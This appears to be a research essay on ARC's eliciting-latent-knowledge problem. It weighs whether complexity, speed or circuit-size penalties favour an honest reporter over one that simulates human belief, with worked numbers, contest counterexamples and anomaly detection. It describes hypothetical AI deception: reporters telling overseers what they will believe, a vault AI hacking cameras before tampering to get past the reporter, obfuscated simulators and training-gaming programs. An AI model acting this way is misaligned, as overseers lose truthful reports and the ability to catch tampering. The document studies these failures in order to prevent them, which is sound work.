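Trainers could try to exclude an incorrect dictionary by checking answers against what happens in the vault, but they would need scientific research to discover the truth in cases that fool observers. Alternatively, they could check the dictionary against what the predictor's parts represent, which would require interpretability research.

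In the second route, interpretability experts would explain pieces of the predictor, starting with small ones, and a reporter would learn to imitate their techniques. The reporter would also trace each concept from its first appearance in training, because history can determine what a word refers to. For example, "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. The reporter is needed because all this would be too much work for experts to do by hand, but it would learn their systematic mistakes along with their skills.

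Even a faithful interpreter might have drawbacks. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a vault's AI had turned an owner's lump of jadeite into nephrite that year. If the owner asked whether the jade was still there, the interpreter would say yes. A better interpreter would add that this answer left out something the owner lacked the concepts to understand. As predictors became more capable, more answers would need that warning. The owner would then have to either trust the AI blindly or lose much of its benefit by restricting it to plans that people understand.

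If this argument is right, a limit of a few per cent rules out every solution. ARC partly agrees about interpretability. When someone proposed rewarding predictors for having readable internals, ARC answered that this might work if the researchers reading them were good enough, but that the success would then come mostly from the researchers' progress. To keep up with an alien way of thinking, developers would need some assurance, which nobody has provided, that every alien model has a comprehensible equivalent that performs as well.

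But the argument does not prove that science and interpretability are the only routes, and it does not estimate how much computation either would need. If techniques carried over from one predictor to the next, the computation used to develop them would be spread across many systems, whereas following every concept through training would have to be repeated for each predictor.

### Overhead as delay

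A rough calculation converts extra computation into time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can get the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. Suppose an honest system needs k times as much computation as the unaligned benchmark. Its developer can match a rival's present performance once efficiency has improved by a factor of k. If both have the same computing power, the developer is behind by

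delay in years = ln k / ln 6

The result depends heavily on the sixfold rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The table adds two slower rates for illustration.

| Computation relative to the benchmark | Delay at sixfold a year | Delay at threefold a year | Delay at 1.5-fold a year |
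|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 19 days | 32 days | 2.8 months |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 7.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

The delays in the sixfold column are quite favourable to expensive solutions. A thousandfold overhead causes only three times as much delay as a tenfold one. A developer with a five-month lead could use twice as much computation for the same performance and still be level with its rival.

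The formula assumes that both developers benefit from the same improvements, that their computing power stays constant, and that k is the same for training and running and does not change as models grow. If both tripled their computing power every year, a tenfold overhead would cause a delay of about 10 months instead of 15. The formula also doesn't measure price, and at any given time the honest system would still need ten times as much computation as an equally capable unaligned one.

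Competitors may be so close in capability that even a modest delay would matter. Ho and colleagues put AI models on a single capability scale and found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or 4.4 months of progress. Doubling the computation would therefore set a leading developer back by roughly the gap between the first model and the tenth.

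A fixed delay also matters more if progress speeds up, because a rival a few months ahead might then be much more capable. Tadepalli models AI systems that do AI research, where efficiency means research output per unit of computation. An honest reporter with overhead k would divide the output of these automated researchers by k. In this model, a constant overhead would slow a self-sustaining acceleration but not prevent one, because the conditions for it depend on rates of return, not on the size of the workforce.

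An overhead that grew as AI improved would do more damage, because it would lower the return on efficiency progress. Tadepalli estimates this return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerates only if the return exceeds 1. At the central estimate, a growing overhead that reduced the return by 7% would stop one developer's progress from accelerating while its rivals' continued to accelerate. So whether the extra computation grows more slowly than the benchmark's, as ARC hopes, may matter more than whether it starts at 10% or 50%.

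## The case that cost penalties can favour the honest reporter

A developer who is willing to spend heavily on an honest reporter still needs training to produce one. Labels alone can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a reporter's size and how much computation it does.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. This kind of diagram is a Bayes net with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. The people giving feedback can't observe some of the variables, such as where the diamond is. An evaluator, either a person or an automated check, makes a best guess at the value of such a variable. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the guess and 0 if it doesn't.

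The theorem has three conditions:

1. The evaluator is right in every situation used for training.
2. The evaluator is wrong in at least one other situation.
3. The training procedure is indifferent between AIs that do as well as possible in training. In other words, it may produce any of them, for all the developers know.

Under these conditions, training may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

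The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an AI that always pursues agreement earns the full reward, but it answers wrongly in the situation where the evaluator is wrong. Since training may produce any AI that earns the full reward, it may produce this one. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

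Economists can get honest reports from people whose goals they can't change. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works only because the winner receives the object. Once deployed, a reporter receives no reward for its answers, so training has to produce honesty that lasts without one.

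Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for computational cost. The AI and its developers share the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and every AI makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so there are no limits on computation. The theorem also represents an AI only by how it behaves in each situation, not by its size or speed, so it implies nothing about whether the translator or the simulator has the lower computational cost.

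A cost penalty removes the indifference, because when two reporters answer equally well, training now favours the one that uses less computation. The theorem then no longer applies, but that does not show that training will select the honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues give an example of a non-indifferent procedure, which keeps training until the AI reaches some level of capability. This procedure rejects weak AIs but cannot distinguish an honest capable AI from a dishonest one.

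### The penalised objective

Christiano and colleagues write out the penalised training procedure in pseudocode. It repeatedly picks a video and a question that people think they can answer unambiguously. A human judgement of the reporter's answer determines the loss, which is zero for a good answer. The procedure then adds the penalty:

L(r) = Q(r) + λR(r)

Here Q(r) is the question-answering loss of reporter r, R(r) is its cost, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The pseudocode uses λ = 0.1. If T is the direct translator and H the human simulator, then

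L(T) − L(H) = [Q(T) − Q(H)] + λ[R(T) − R(H)]

With perfect labels the first bracket is zero, so R alone decides between the two, whatever the value of λ.

The value of λ matters once the labels contain mistakes. Suppose labellers are fooled on five questions out of 10,000, and each answer marked wrong adds a loss of 1. The translator's average loss is then 0.0005 higher than the simulator's. With λ = 0.1, the translator still has the lower total loss if its computational cost is more than 0.005 below the simulator's. A penalty can therefore make up for a few bad labels, which training on the labels alone cannot do.

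However, too strong a penalty favours useless reporters because they need little computation. If the right answer to 90% of the training questions is "yes", a reporter that always answers "yes" has a loss of 0.1 and uses almost no computation. A translator with no loss that uses 2 units of computation beats it only if λ is below 0.05.

The pseudocode penalises complexity by setting R to the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Christiano and colleagues use this as a stand-in and warn that a real version would need care. Two networks that compute the same thing can get different penalties. Multiplying a number by 10 and then by 0.1 gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 twice, but the squared weights add up to 100.01 in the first case and 2 in the second. Description length would be a more principled measure, but no general procedure can find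 a reporter's shortest description. Common training methods such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and early stopping also tend to favour simpler networks.

If the penalty is on running time, R is the time the reporter takes to answer. This works only if training can change that time. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of arithmetic for every question, whatever its weights, so every candidate would receive the same penalty. The reporter therefore needs some way to stop early or skip work. In practice, developers would calculate the time from the network's design and the input instead of measuring it with a clock, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

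### A whole human model or a few concepts

The argument for penalising complexity is that imitating a person takes a lot of information. The human simulator needs the person's entire model of the world and a way to do inference in it. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state. It does not need to represent how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another, because the predictor has already computed this.

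Suppose the human's Bayes net has 10,000 yes-or-no variables, each with five parents. Each variable has one probability for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations of its parents' values, so the simulator has to store 320,000 probabilities and 50,000 connections. If each translation rule takes 20 numbers, a translator for all 10,000 concepts takes 200,000 numbers and is the simpler reporter. If each rule takes 40, the translator takes 400,000 and the simulator is simpler.

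Christiano and colleagues suggest improving the honest reporter's odds by training a separate reporter for a narrow set of questions, such as where diamonds are, or even for one fixed question. If answering that question involves three concepts, the translator needs only three rules, which is 30,000 numbers even at 10,000 per rule. They argue that the simulator does not shrink in the same way, because a person's conclusion about the diamond depends on beliefs about many other things. Developers who trusted the narrow reporter could then train a more general one to agree with it.

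This argument depends on the simulator having to supply its own model of people. A good predictor may already contain one, since people affect what cameras show. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. The simulator would then need little more than a way to find the model and feed it the footage, which would remove much of the translator's advantage.

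Keeping the two networks separate might prevent this. ARC does not focus on the problem, because a simulator with its own human model can still be simpler than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

The argument for penalising running time is that the simulator repeats the kind of work the predictor has already done. Even to answer one simple question, the simulator has to run inference in the human's net, while the translator may be able to look up the answer.

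Suppose a theft combines three of the hundred camera weaknesses that a person could think of. A simulator that works backwards from the footage may have to check many of the 161,700 possible combinations. The predictor has already identified the three weaknesses in predicting the footage, so the translator can read off the result.

If the simulator always took the same amount of time, a large enough predictor would still make the translator slower, because there would be more and more nodes to look through. But Christiano and colleagues define the simulator as doing the best inference it can, and better inference takes more computation. Let c(ε) be the computation the simulator needs to bring its error rate down to ε, and let t be the computation the translator needs for the same error rate. The translator is faster if

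t < c(ε)

The right-hand side can grow quickly as ε falls. For example, if the simulator estimates probabilities by sampling possible worlds at random, cutting its sampling error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. The translator starts from inference the predictor has already done. Larger predictors do more inference, so this advantage might last as predictors improve.

Christiano and colleagues think this can work only if the training questions involve hard inference and the translator does better on them than the simulator can with a similar amount of computation. An encrypted message would not help, because decoding it could be too hard for both the translator and the simulator. Switching to translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator would. They don't know whether a dataset can meet these conditions, but they find this idea much more hopeful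 than the ones they considered earlier.

ARC would also settle for a reporter that is only partly honest. A reporter might use direct translation for part of its work and add dishonest shortcuts to save time. Training would then at least have found a translator, which developers could try to extract. ARC thinks that finding any task for which translation is the best method may be the hardest part of the problem.

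Another version of the speed penalty also charges the reporter for the predictor's work:

R = the predictor's computation for everything the reporter reads + the reporter's own computation

The human simulator needs all of the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator can stop reading the predictor's computation earlier. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who hides the theft behind a fake screen that tears long afterwards. Suppose the theft happens in minute 10 of an hour of footage, and the predictor uses 100 units of computation for each minute. The translator then needs 1,000 units of the predictor's computation and the simulator needs 6,000, plus whatever computation each does itself. This advantage disappears when a reporter can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true.

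### Speed priors and circuit priors

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger examined the case for speed in more detail in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A prior assigns weights to possible models before any data come in. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, so a reporter 30 bits longer than another starts about a billion times less probable. A speed prior gives more weight to models that compute less. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a later review of these arguments, treats such a prior as a penalty added to the loss.

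Hubinger accepts ARC's argument that some speed prior might favour the direct translator, because no reporter can do perfect inference and the translator starts with some of the work already done. He is more sceptical than ARC that anyone could find such a prior. It would have to penalise length as well as slowness, because the fastest reporter may be a lookup table that stores the training answers and fails on everything else. The result then depends on how the prior weighs length against speed.

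In this made-up example, K is a reporter's length in bits and T is the number of steps it takes.

| Reporter | K | T | K + log₂ T | K + T/10 | T alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 300 | 50 | 305.6 | 305 | 50 |
| Human simulator | 200 | 5,000 | 212.3 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Lookup table | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000.1 | 1 |

Each formula selects the reporter with the lowest score. Penalising T alone selects the lookup table. The formula K + log₂ T, which Demski uses to define L-knowledge, selects the simulator, because even a hundredfold increase in time adds less than seven bits to the score. Only K + T/10 selects the translator. Someone who knew the lengths and times of all three reporters could choose a suitable formula, but developers would have to choose one without knowing them.

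Hubinger thinks the best option may be to penalise circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and the number of gates reflects both the length of the circuit's description and how much computation it does. Counting gates therefore fixes the trade-off between length and computation, so there is no weighting to tune. It also discourages memorisation. If storing each of 10,000 answers takes 20 gates, a lookup table needs 200,000 gates, so a reporter that can compute the answers with 50,000 gets a smaller penalty. Hubinger knows of no strong reason why circuit size would strike the right balance for ELK, or why it wouldn't.

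Even a prior that selects some translator might select one that works badly on new cases. In Hubinger's example, spheres bounce around in a box, and during training most collide only with their neighbours. A simplicity prior favours applying one rule to every pair, while a speed prior favours checking only nearby pairs. With 100 spheres there are 4,950 pairs, but if each sphere has six neighbours, only 300 are nearby. The faster program fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data would help, and a penalty on circuit size might still produce a rule that works throughout each small region.

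Experiments with neural networks give another reason for caution. As networks get larger, their performance on new data often improves, then gets worse, and then improves again. It is worst when a network is only just large enough to fit its training data. The smallest network that fits the data, which also uses the least computation, therefore tends to be a bad choice. Hubinger replies that developers could penalise the number of layers instead, which may do less harm because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well.

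The human brain has a great deal of memory but is slow at long chains of computation, so it presumably relies mostly on methods that need few steps. Hubinger takes this as evidence that a strong speed prior is compatible with high ability, although other features of the brain may matter more.

Researchers have made a similar argument about deceptive programs, which behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. Such programs need extra computation to work out how to behave, and *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that penalising computation used during training disfavours them. But Hubinger points out that a program with memory could work this out once and store the result. A human simulator might similarly store conclusions that it needs for many questions, which would reduce the translator's speed advantage.

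A refinement called the circuit distillation prior gives the translator credit for being specific to one predictor. A translator works only if the predictor keeps the right information in the right places, so the translator's design reveals a lot about the predictor. A simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people reveals only that part. The prior measures the cost of the reporter plus the cost of specifying the predictor once the reporter is known. On the proposal's approximations, the translator wins if

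size of translator < size of simulator + size of the predictor apart from its model of people

If the simulator has 1,000 gates and the predictor has 5,000, of which 500 model people, the proposed prior favours the translator even if it has up to 5,500 gates. A plain circuit prior would favour it only if it had fewer than 1,000. The proposal defines this prior mathematically but leaves open how to train a network with it. The proposed prior also fails if the translator is much larger than the simulator and the predictor together.

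### Where the penalties should work

These arguments are strongest when the predictor is modest in size, the human model is large, and inference in the human model is hard. A modest predictor keeps the translation rules short and quick to apply. A large human model makes the simulator long, unless the simulator can reuse a human model already in the predictor. Hard inference makes the simulator slow, as long as the predictor has already solved the relevant problems and the training questions depend on their answers.

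In ARC's Game of Life example, the inhabitants think in terms of a few kinds of object, most of them patterns of 3 to 13 live cells. The translator has to store these patterns. The simulator has to store how the objects behave, including how often the debris from a collision turns into each kind. In such a simple world, the two reporters might be similar in length.

The difference in running time is much larger. The translator checks each cell history on the predictor's list once for the right pattern. In the pseudocode by Christiano and colleagues, the simulator takes each cell history, works out what people would observe, and then goes through all the object histories that could explain it. With 1,000 cell histories and 10,000 object histories, the translator makes 1,000 checks and the simulator makes 10 million. This comparison relies on the patterns being small, because the translator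 has to check every cell in them.

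## The case that cost penalties fail when the predictor is large enough

The translator is quick in the Game of Life example because familiar objects cover only a few cells. If each object covered billions of cells, checking for one could take longer than working out what the inhabitants would conclude.

Christiano and colleagues' main objection to cost penalties is that the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the human simulator does not. The direct translator has to find human concepts in the predictor's state, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated that could become. The concern goes back to an earlier essay, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, which considers an AI for which copying people is simpler than answering honestly.

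### A fixed cost and a growing one

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on both the limit and the penalty. Suppose the human simulator takes 10⁹ bits to describe regardless of the predictor's size, the direct translator takes 0.1% as many bits as the predictor, and the limit allows a reporter 0.5% as many. ARC's conditions limit computation, not description length, but the arithmetic is the same.

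| Predictor | Cost limit | Translator | Simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ bits | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | Only the translator is within the limit |
| 5 × 10¹¹ bits | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁹ | Both are within the limit, and a penalty selects the translator |
| 10¹³ bits | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Both are within the limit, and a penalty selects the simulator |

For predictors smaller than 2 × 10¹¹ bits, the limit excludes the simulator. Between that size and 10¹² bits, both reporters fit within the limit, and a penalty on length selects the translator. Above 10¹² bits, the simulator is shorter, so the penalty selects it instead. Strengthening the penalty increases the simulator's advantage, and removing the penalty leaves the two reporters tied on the training data.

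A tighter limit would exclude the simulator for longer as the predictor grows. But the limit must be at least 0.1% to allow the translator, and a 0.1% limit allows the simulator at 10¹² bits, exactly the point where the simulator becomes shorter than the translator. Any fixed percentage large enough to allow the translator therefore also allows the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

ARC would ideally like the extra cost to grow more slowly than the benchmark's, which is harder for this translator to achieve. Suppose the limit is 0.5% for a predictor of 10¹¹ bits and grows with the square root of the predictor's size. The simulator fits once the predictor reaches 4 × 10¹¹ bits. Above 2.5 × 10¹² bits, the translator no longer fits, so the limit excludes the honest reporter and allows the dishonest one.

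The argument does not include an estimate of how large a predictor has to be before the penalty fails. Christiano and colleagues think the messiness of real networks might postpone the problem to larger sizes. A method that works for a tidy Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a real network with up to 10¹², because most of the real network's parameters would not belong to a single model in which inference takes place. A method that fails at 10¹² parameters still counts as a failure under the worst-case standard, but developers who never intended to build anything that large could reasonably use it.

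The argument also assumes that the amount of computation the simulator needs stays fixed, although the people it simulates learn. The Alignment Research Center says it has in mind a simulator of people at the end of a long process in which AI helps them train another AI, which helps them train the next. It accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might even answer every question correctly, but showing this would require a new argument.

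Some entrants in ARC's 2022 contest proposed training the reporter on the judgements of more and more careful people, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the reporter might instead learn to imitate somebody slightly more careful than anyone in the training data. If that person would still miss some kinds of tampering, so would the reporter.

### From rigid bodies to fields

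Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth in complexity with a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator only has to recognise body-shaped objects. If it represents only molecules, the translator also needs a definition of which arrangements of molecules make up a body. Atoms, and then fields, require further definitions. At every level, the simulator still counts the people that an observer would see in the footage.

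Training a reporter for one narrow question helps less than it first seems to. The human net described earlier, with 10,000 variables, takes 370,000 numbers to store, including its connections. A translator that needs three rules of 10,000 numbers each takes only 30,000. But if each extra layer of abstraction makes the rules ten times longer, the translator takes 300,000 numbers after one layer and 3 million after two, far more than the simulator's 370,000.

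If each layer instead added 10,000 numbers to the total, the translator would need more than 34 extra layers to become longer than the simulator. Layers could add length this way if the translator defined molecules in terms of atoms once and reused that definition in every rule. The argument works only if the mismatch keeps getting harder to translate, and more layers alone do not guarantee that.

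Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is not very realistic and that nobody could extend it forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they expect other mismatches to have a similar effect. They add that the inner workings of existing deep learning models look complicated enough for translation to be complex, even if it is possible.

### Training questions that are too easy

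A larger predictor can also make the translator slower. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where answering almost any question might mean looking at a great many of them. Even if the work on each node is trivial, the total could be large.

The simulator only has to solve the inference problems that affect its training loss, so its work may stop growing as the predictor improves. The hope for a speed penalty was that a better predictor would set a higher standard for inference and make the simulator's work grow too. Although the world contains hard enough inference problems, a simulator that can answer every training question correctly in C steps gains nothing from further inference. For the penalty to favor the translator, the translator then has to take fewer than C steps, and C does not depend on the size of the predictor.

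A simulator that checks all 161,700 combinations of three camera weaknesses out of a hundred, at 1,000 steps per check, takes about 160 million steps. A translator that looks at 0.01% of the nodes in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, at one step per node, takes a billion. The penalty therefore selects the simulator, even though it searches every combination and the translator reuses the predictor's work.

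The trainers could ask harder questions. Searching combinations of five weaknesses would take about 75 billion steps, so the translator would again need far fewer steps than the search. If the predictor then grew to 10¹⁵ nodes, the translator would take 100 billion steps, which is more than the search. So the training questions would have to get harder as predictors got larger.

A trusted operator knows which weaknesses a plan exploits, and so can set some very hard questions and supply the answers. But such a question gives the translator an advantage only if the predictor has already had to solve it.

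Christiano and colleagues leave finding a dataset of such questions to future research. Their counterexample works if training contains only manageable inference problems, which seems quite likely unless someone deliberately designs it otherwise.

### The robber who tampers first

The penalty that also counts the predictor's computation against the reporter has a different weakness. In ARC's pseudocode for it, the reporter receives the predictor's random inputs instead of its finished state, so it has to recompute whatever it uses, and the penalty includes the time this takes.

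When the predictor is very large, every further step takes a lot of computation, so a reporter can save a lot by stopping early. It might run a rough, fast simulation whose result is sometimes certain enough to settle the question. Even a computationally intensive search for shortcuts is worthwhile if it occasionally avoids a great deal of computation.

An honest reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it had a good argument that the diamond will be in the room. A dishonest reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it had a good argument that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. Any argument that satisfies the honest reporter also satisfies the dishonest one, so the dishonest reporter never has to wait longer and may be able to answer sooner.

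Suppose in one training case a robber hacks the camera in minute 10 so that it will always show the diamond. In minute 40 a guard arrives and the robber gives up. People think the diamond is safe, and they are right. If the predictor uses 100 units of computation per minute of footage, the dishonest reporter can stop after 1,000 units, while the honest one needs 4,000.

If one training case in a thousand is like this, the dishonest reporter saves three units of compute per question on average. It has the lower penalty if searching for the extra arguments takes less than three units. If the predictor uses ten times as much compute, the average saving is 30 units, while the search may take no more compute than before.

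Christiano and colleagues describe how this goes wrong once the reporter is in use. A competent robber first hacks the camera so well that nobody will ever find a clue, and steals the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. Once the camera is hacked, the theft may still be uncertain, but it is already certain that people will not believe it happened, so the dishonest reporter reports that the diamond is safe. The vault's own AI might also hack the camera before tampering with the diamond, if only tampering in that order gets past the reporter.

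This reporter is still partly honest, because it looks for true arguments about the diamond as well as arguments about what people will believe. If developers knew exactly which shortcuts it used, they could train a translator to work well with those shortcuts and then remove the shortcuts, but in general they would not know. Christiano and colleagues give less than a 50% chance that better penalties would reliably force bad reporters to contain a translator in this way.

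Contest entrants proposed several variations, such as penalising the number of the predictor's variables that a reporter reads. The Alignment Research Center answered that predicting what people will believe may sometimes take fewer variables than determining the truth. Others suggested giving the reporter a small, fixed set of variables for each question. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of statements and a fact's position depends on the order in which the predictor added them. Choosing the variables at random, and training many reporters on different selections, may not help either. If the simulator needs far fewer variables than the translator, nearly every selection that is enough for translation could also be enough for simulation.

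### What grows in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to make the argument more precise. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The predictor uses these rules to assign probabilities to whole histories of the grid. The grid's inhabitants use seven kinds of object to explain the cell counts they see.

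Five of these are specific patterns, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The others are catch-all categories called "active", for debris that grows and shrinks at random, and "stable", for anything that stays still. Active debris emits one of these five-cell patterns on 2% of steps.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an early draft that ARC's report replaced, describes how an intruder could deceive such people. They see one number for each square of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, and they protect something valuable with thick walls of unmoving cells. The intruder turns part of a wall into a churning mass with a constant total number of live cells. The numbers people see stay the same, so a human simulator would report an intact wall. A translator would look at the cells themselves and report the churning mass.

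The translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns it stores. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. A large spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) can move in about as simple a way as a small one.

Suppose the translator needs one bit per cell for each of five patterns, while the simulator needs 1,000 bits plus 100 times the square root of the number of cells in a pattern. With 13-cell patterns, the translator takes 65 bits and the simulator about 1,360. With 10,000-cell patterns, the translator takes 50,000 bits and the simulator 11,000. The simulator is the shorter reporter once patterns exceed about 750 cells.

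This comparison counts only the patterns and the behavioural rules, because Christiano and colleagues assume the rest of both programs is simple. They also assume the translator must store every cell. But a pattern with many repeated parts could have a much shorter description, and then the translator might stay short even for very large objects.

The argument about running time rests on the assumption that people see the world more coarsely as its objects get larger. The time needed to check whether a history of objects fits the observations then grows more slowly than the number of cells. The translator has to check every cell in a pattern, so its running time grows in direct proportion to the number of cells.

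In the earlier comparison, the simulator made 10,000 times as many checks as the translator. If a translator's check takes one step per cell and a simulator's check always takes one step, the translator becomes slower once a pattern has more than 10,000 cells. If the simulator's check takes the square root of the number of cells, the translator stays faster up to 100 million cells. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, far more than either threshold, so the translator would be slower in both cases if the predictor tracked every atom. A translator could save time by checking a random sample of the atoms, but it might miss a fake that differed in only a few places.

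The comparison also assumes that obtaining the observations takes little computation. In the pseudocode, the simulator counts the live cells for each cell history, which takes longer when the blocks are larger. The assumption is reasonable if the simulator can reuse counts that the predictor has already made.

The pseudocode for human inference also contains a slip. It starts from the predictor's prior, which covers histories of cells, but then treats those histories as histories of objects. Christiano and colleagues evidently meant the human's prior, which they define just before. If the simulator used the predictor's prior, the amount of computation it needs would depend on the predictor's model, and the argument that this amount can stay small would no longer hold.

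### Too much weight on speed

Developers might respond by giving speed more weight and length less. This helps if the translator is longer than the simulator but faster. If they take this too far, however, the penalty selects a lookup table, where a search that halves the list at each step can find one entry among a billion in about 30 steps.

Suppose the total penalty is K + wT, where K is length in bits, T is the number of steps, and w is the weight on speed. The simulator takes 10⁹ bits and 10⁹ steps. The table stores a billion questions at 100 bits each, so it takes 10¹¹ bits, but it runs in 30 steps. The translator's length and running time both grow with the predictor.

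| Translator | Cheaper than the simulator if | Cheaper than the table if | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ bits, 10⁷ steps | w is above 9 | w is below 9,000 | 9 to 9,000 |
| 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, 5 × 10⁷ steps | w is above 52 | w is below 1,000 | 52 to 1,000 |
| 10¹¹ bits, 10⁸ steps | w is above 110 | Never | None |

With the smallest translator, a wide range of weights selects an honest reporter. With a translator ten times as large, no weight does, because low weights select the simulator and all higher weights select the table.

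Ten times as much training data would make the table ten times longer. Weights between 110 and 9,000 would then select even the largest of these translators. But more data of the same kind would not change the simulator. Once the translator takes 10⁹ steps, it is as slow as the simulator and much longer, so every weight selects the simulator.

Developers can detect a lookup table by testing the reporter on new but easy cases, but the human simulator would pass that test. If they reduced the weight on speed until the reporter passed, they could easily end up with the simulator.

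A simulator can also fit better labels by memorising corrections. Suppose trainers somehow found the true answers to a billion yes-or-no questions that fool people. A simulator could store the corrections in little more than one bit each, bringing its length to roughly 2 × 10⁹ bits. If the translator took 10¹⁰ bits, a penalty on length would still favour the simulator.

### The contest and its modified simulators

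The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches that ARC had also considered. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC awarded a prize when it thought a proposal dealt with all the counterexamples it had already listed. It later described a further counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

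Several counterexamples start with a simulator that needs much less computation than the translator and add something small to it. One of these is a counterexample to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary. Trainers could reward a reporter if its answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The ordinary simulator's answers would vary less because it can't distinguish worlds with identical footage.

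ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if that world were real. If a person would be 98% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter says "yes" for about 98% of the possible seeds and "no" for the rest. Its answers vary between worlds with identical footage, but the "no" answers are unrelated to actual thefts. Picking a world adds little computation to the simulator. Proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions, because ARC had already published the case in which the simulator is much simpler and faster.

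Other entrants tried to detect the human model inside the simulator. A second AI could try to predict what people will do from the reporter's internal activity. If it succeeded, the reporter would probably contain a model of people, and training could penalise the reporter. Trainers could also measure how much they have to alter a reporter before it predicts human behaviour well.

ARC replied that the simulator could be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it behaves as before but its workings are very hard to understand or reuse. With the strongest form, indistinguishability obfuscation, the second AI could do essentially nothing with the simulator except run it. ARC says many people consider this form possible, and that much simpler kinds would defeat the proposals it received. Working out what the obfuscated program does could be harder than learning a model of people from scratch.

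Obfuscation makes the simulator longer and slower, but this favors the translator only until the predictor becomes large enough. In the example at the start of this section, the simulator takes 10⁹ bits and the translator takes 0.1% as many bits as the predictor. If obfuscation made the simulator a hundred times longer, the translator would remain the shorter reporter until the predictor reached 10¹⁴ bits instead of 10¹². ARC does not argue that gradient descent is likely to find an obfuscated simulator. Simple forms of obfuscation seem much more plausible than cryptographic ones, but under the worst-case standard either would be enough for a counterexample.

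A modified simulator also defeats proposals to hide parts of the input at random. Entrants hoped that the simulator would perform poorly if the visible parts did not show whether the footage contained a clue to the tampering. ARC's version predicts as well as it can what people would say, given the visible parts and the fact that people were confident enough to answer. Training many reporters and keeping those that agree helps only if some of them are already honest, and if the penalties favour simulators, the simulators may be the ones that agree.

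### Choosing the simplest argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried preferring simpler explanations of the predictor's behaviour. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01%. Gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally, cause this correlation by passing A and then B.

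The scientists train a model to predict the sensor readings, then look for an argument, based on how the model works, for why the readings are correlated. In this example, the argument is that gliders sometimes appear at the start and usually meet nothing on the way from A to B. To decide whether a glider caused a particular pair of readings, the scientists check whether a glider appeared at the start and met nothing on the way in that case.

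Other events can produce the same readings. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the other 0.01%. If the scientists ask for the simplest argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation, they can hope to get one that leaves out acorns, and so avoid mistaking an acorn for a glider. Similarly, an argument for why cameras usually show a diamond might leave out the rare cases of camera tampering.

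The Alignment Research Center thinks this works better than the other penalties on reporters it considered, but does not always work, and it has stopped focusing on it. It now prefers to look for any argument that explains most of the correlation in training but does not apply to the new case, and to treat the new case as a possible anomaly if such an argument exists. The scientists then no longer have to rely on the simplest argument being the right one, but they may get false alarms. For example, if a rare machine in the grid produces a stream of real gliders, this method may flag them because they formed in an unusual way.

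## Does honest translation stay cheap relative to the predictor?

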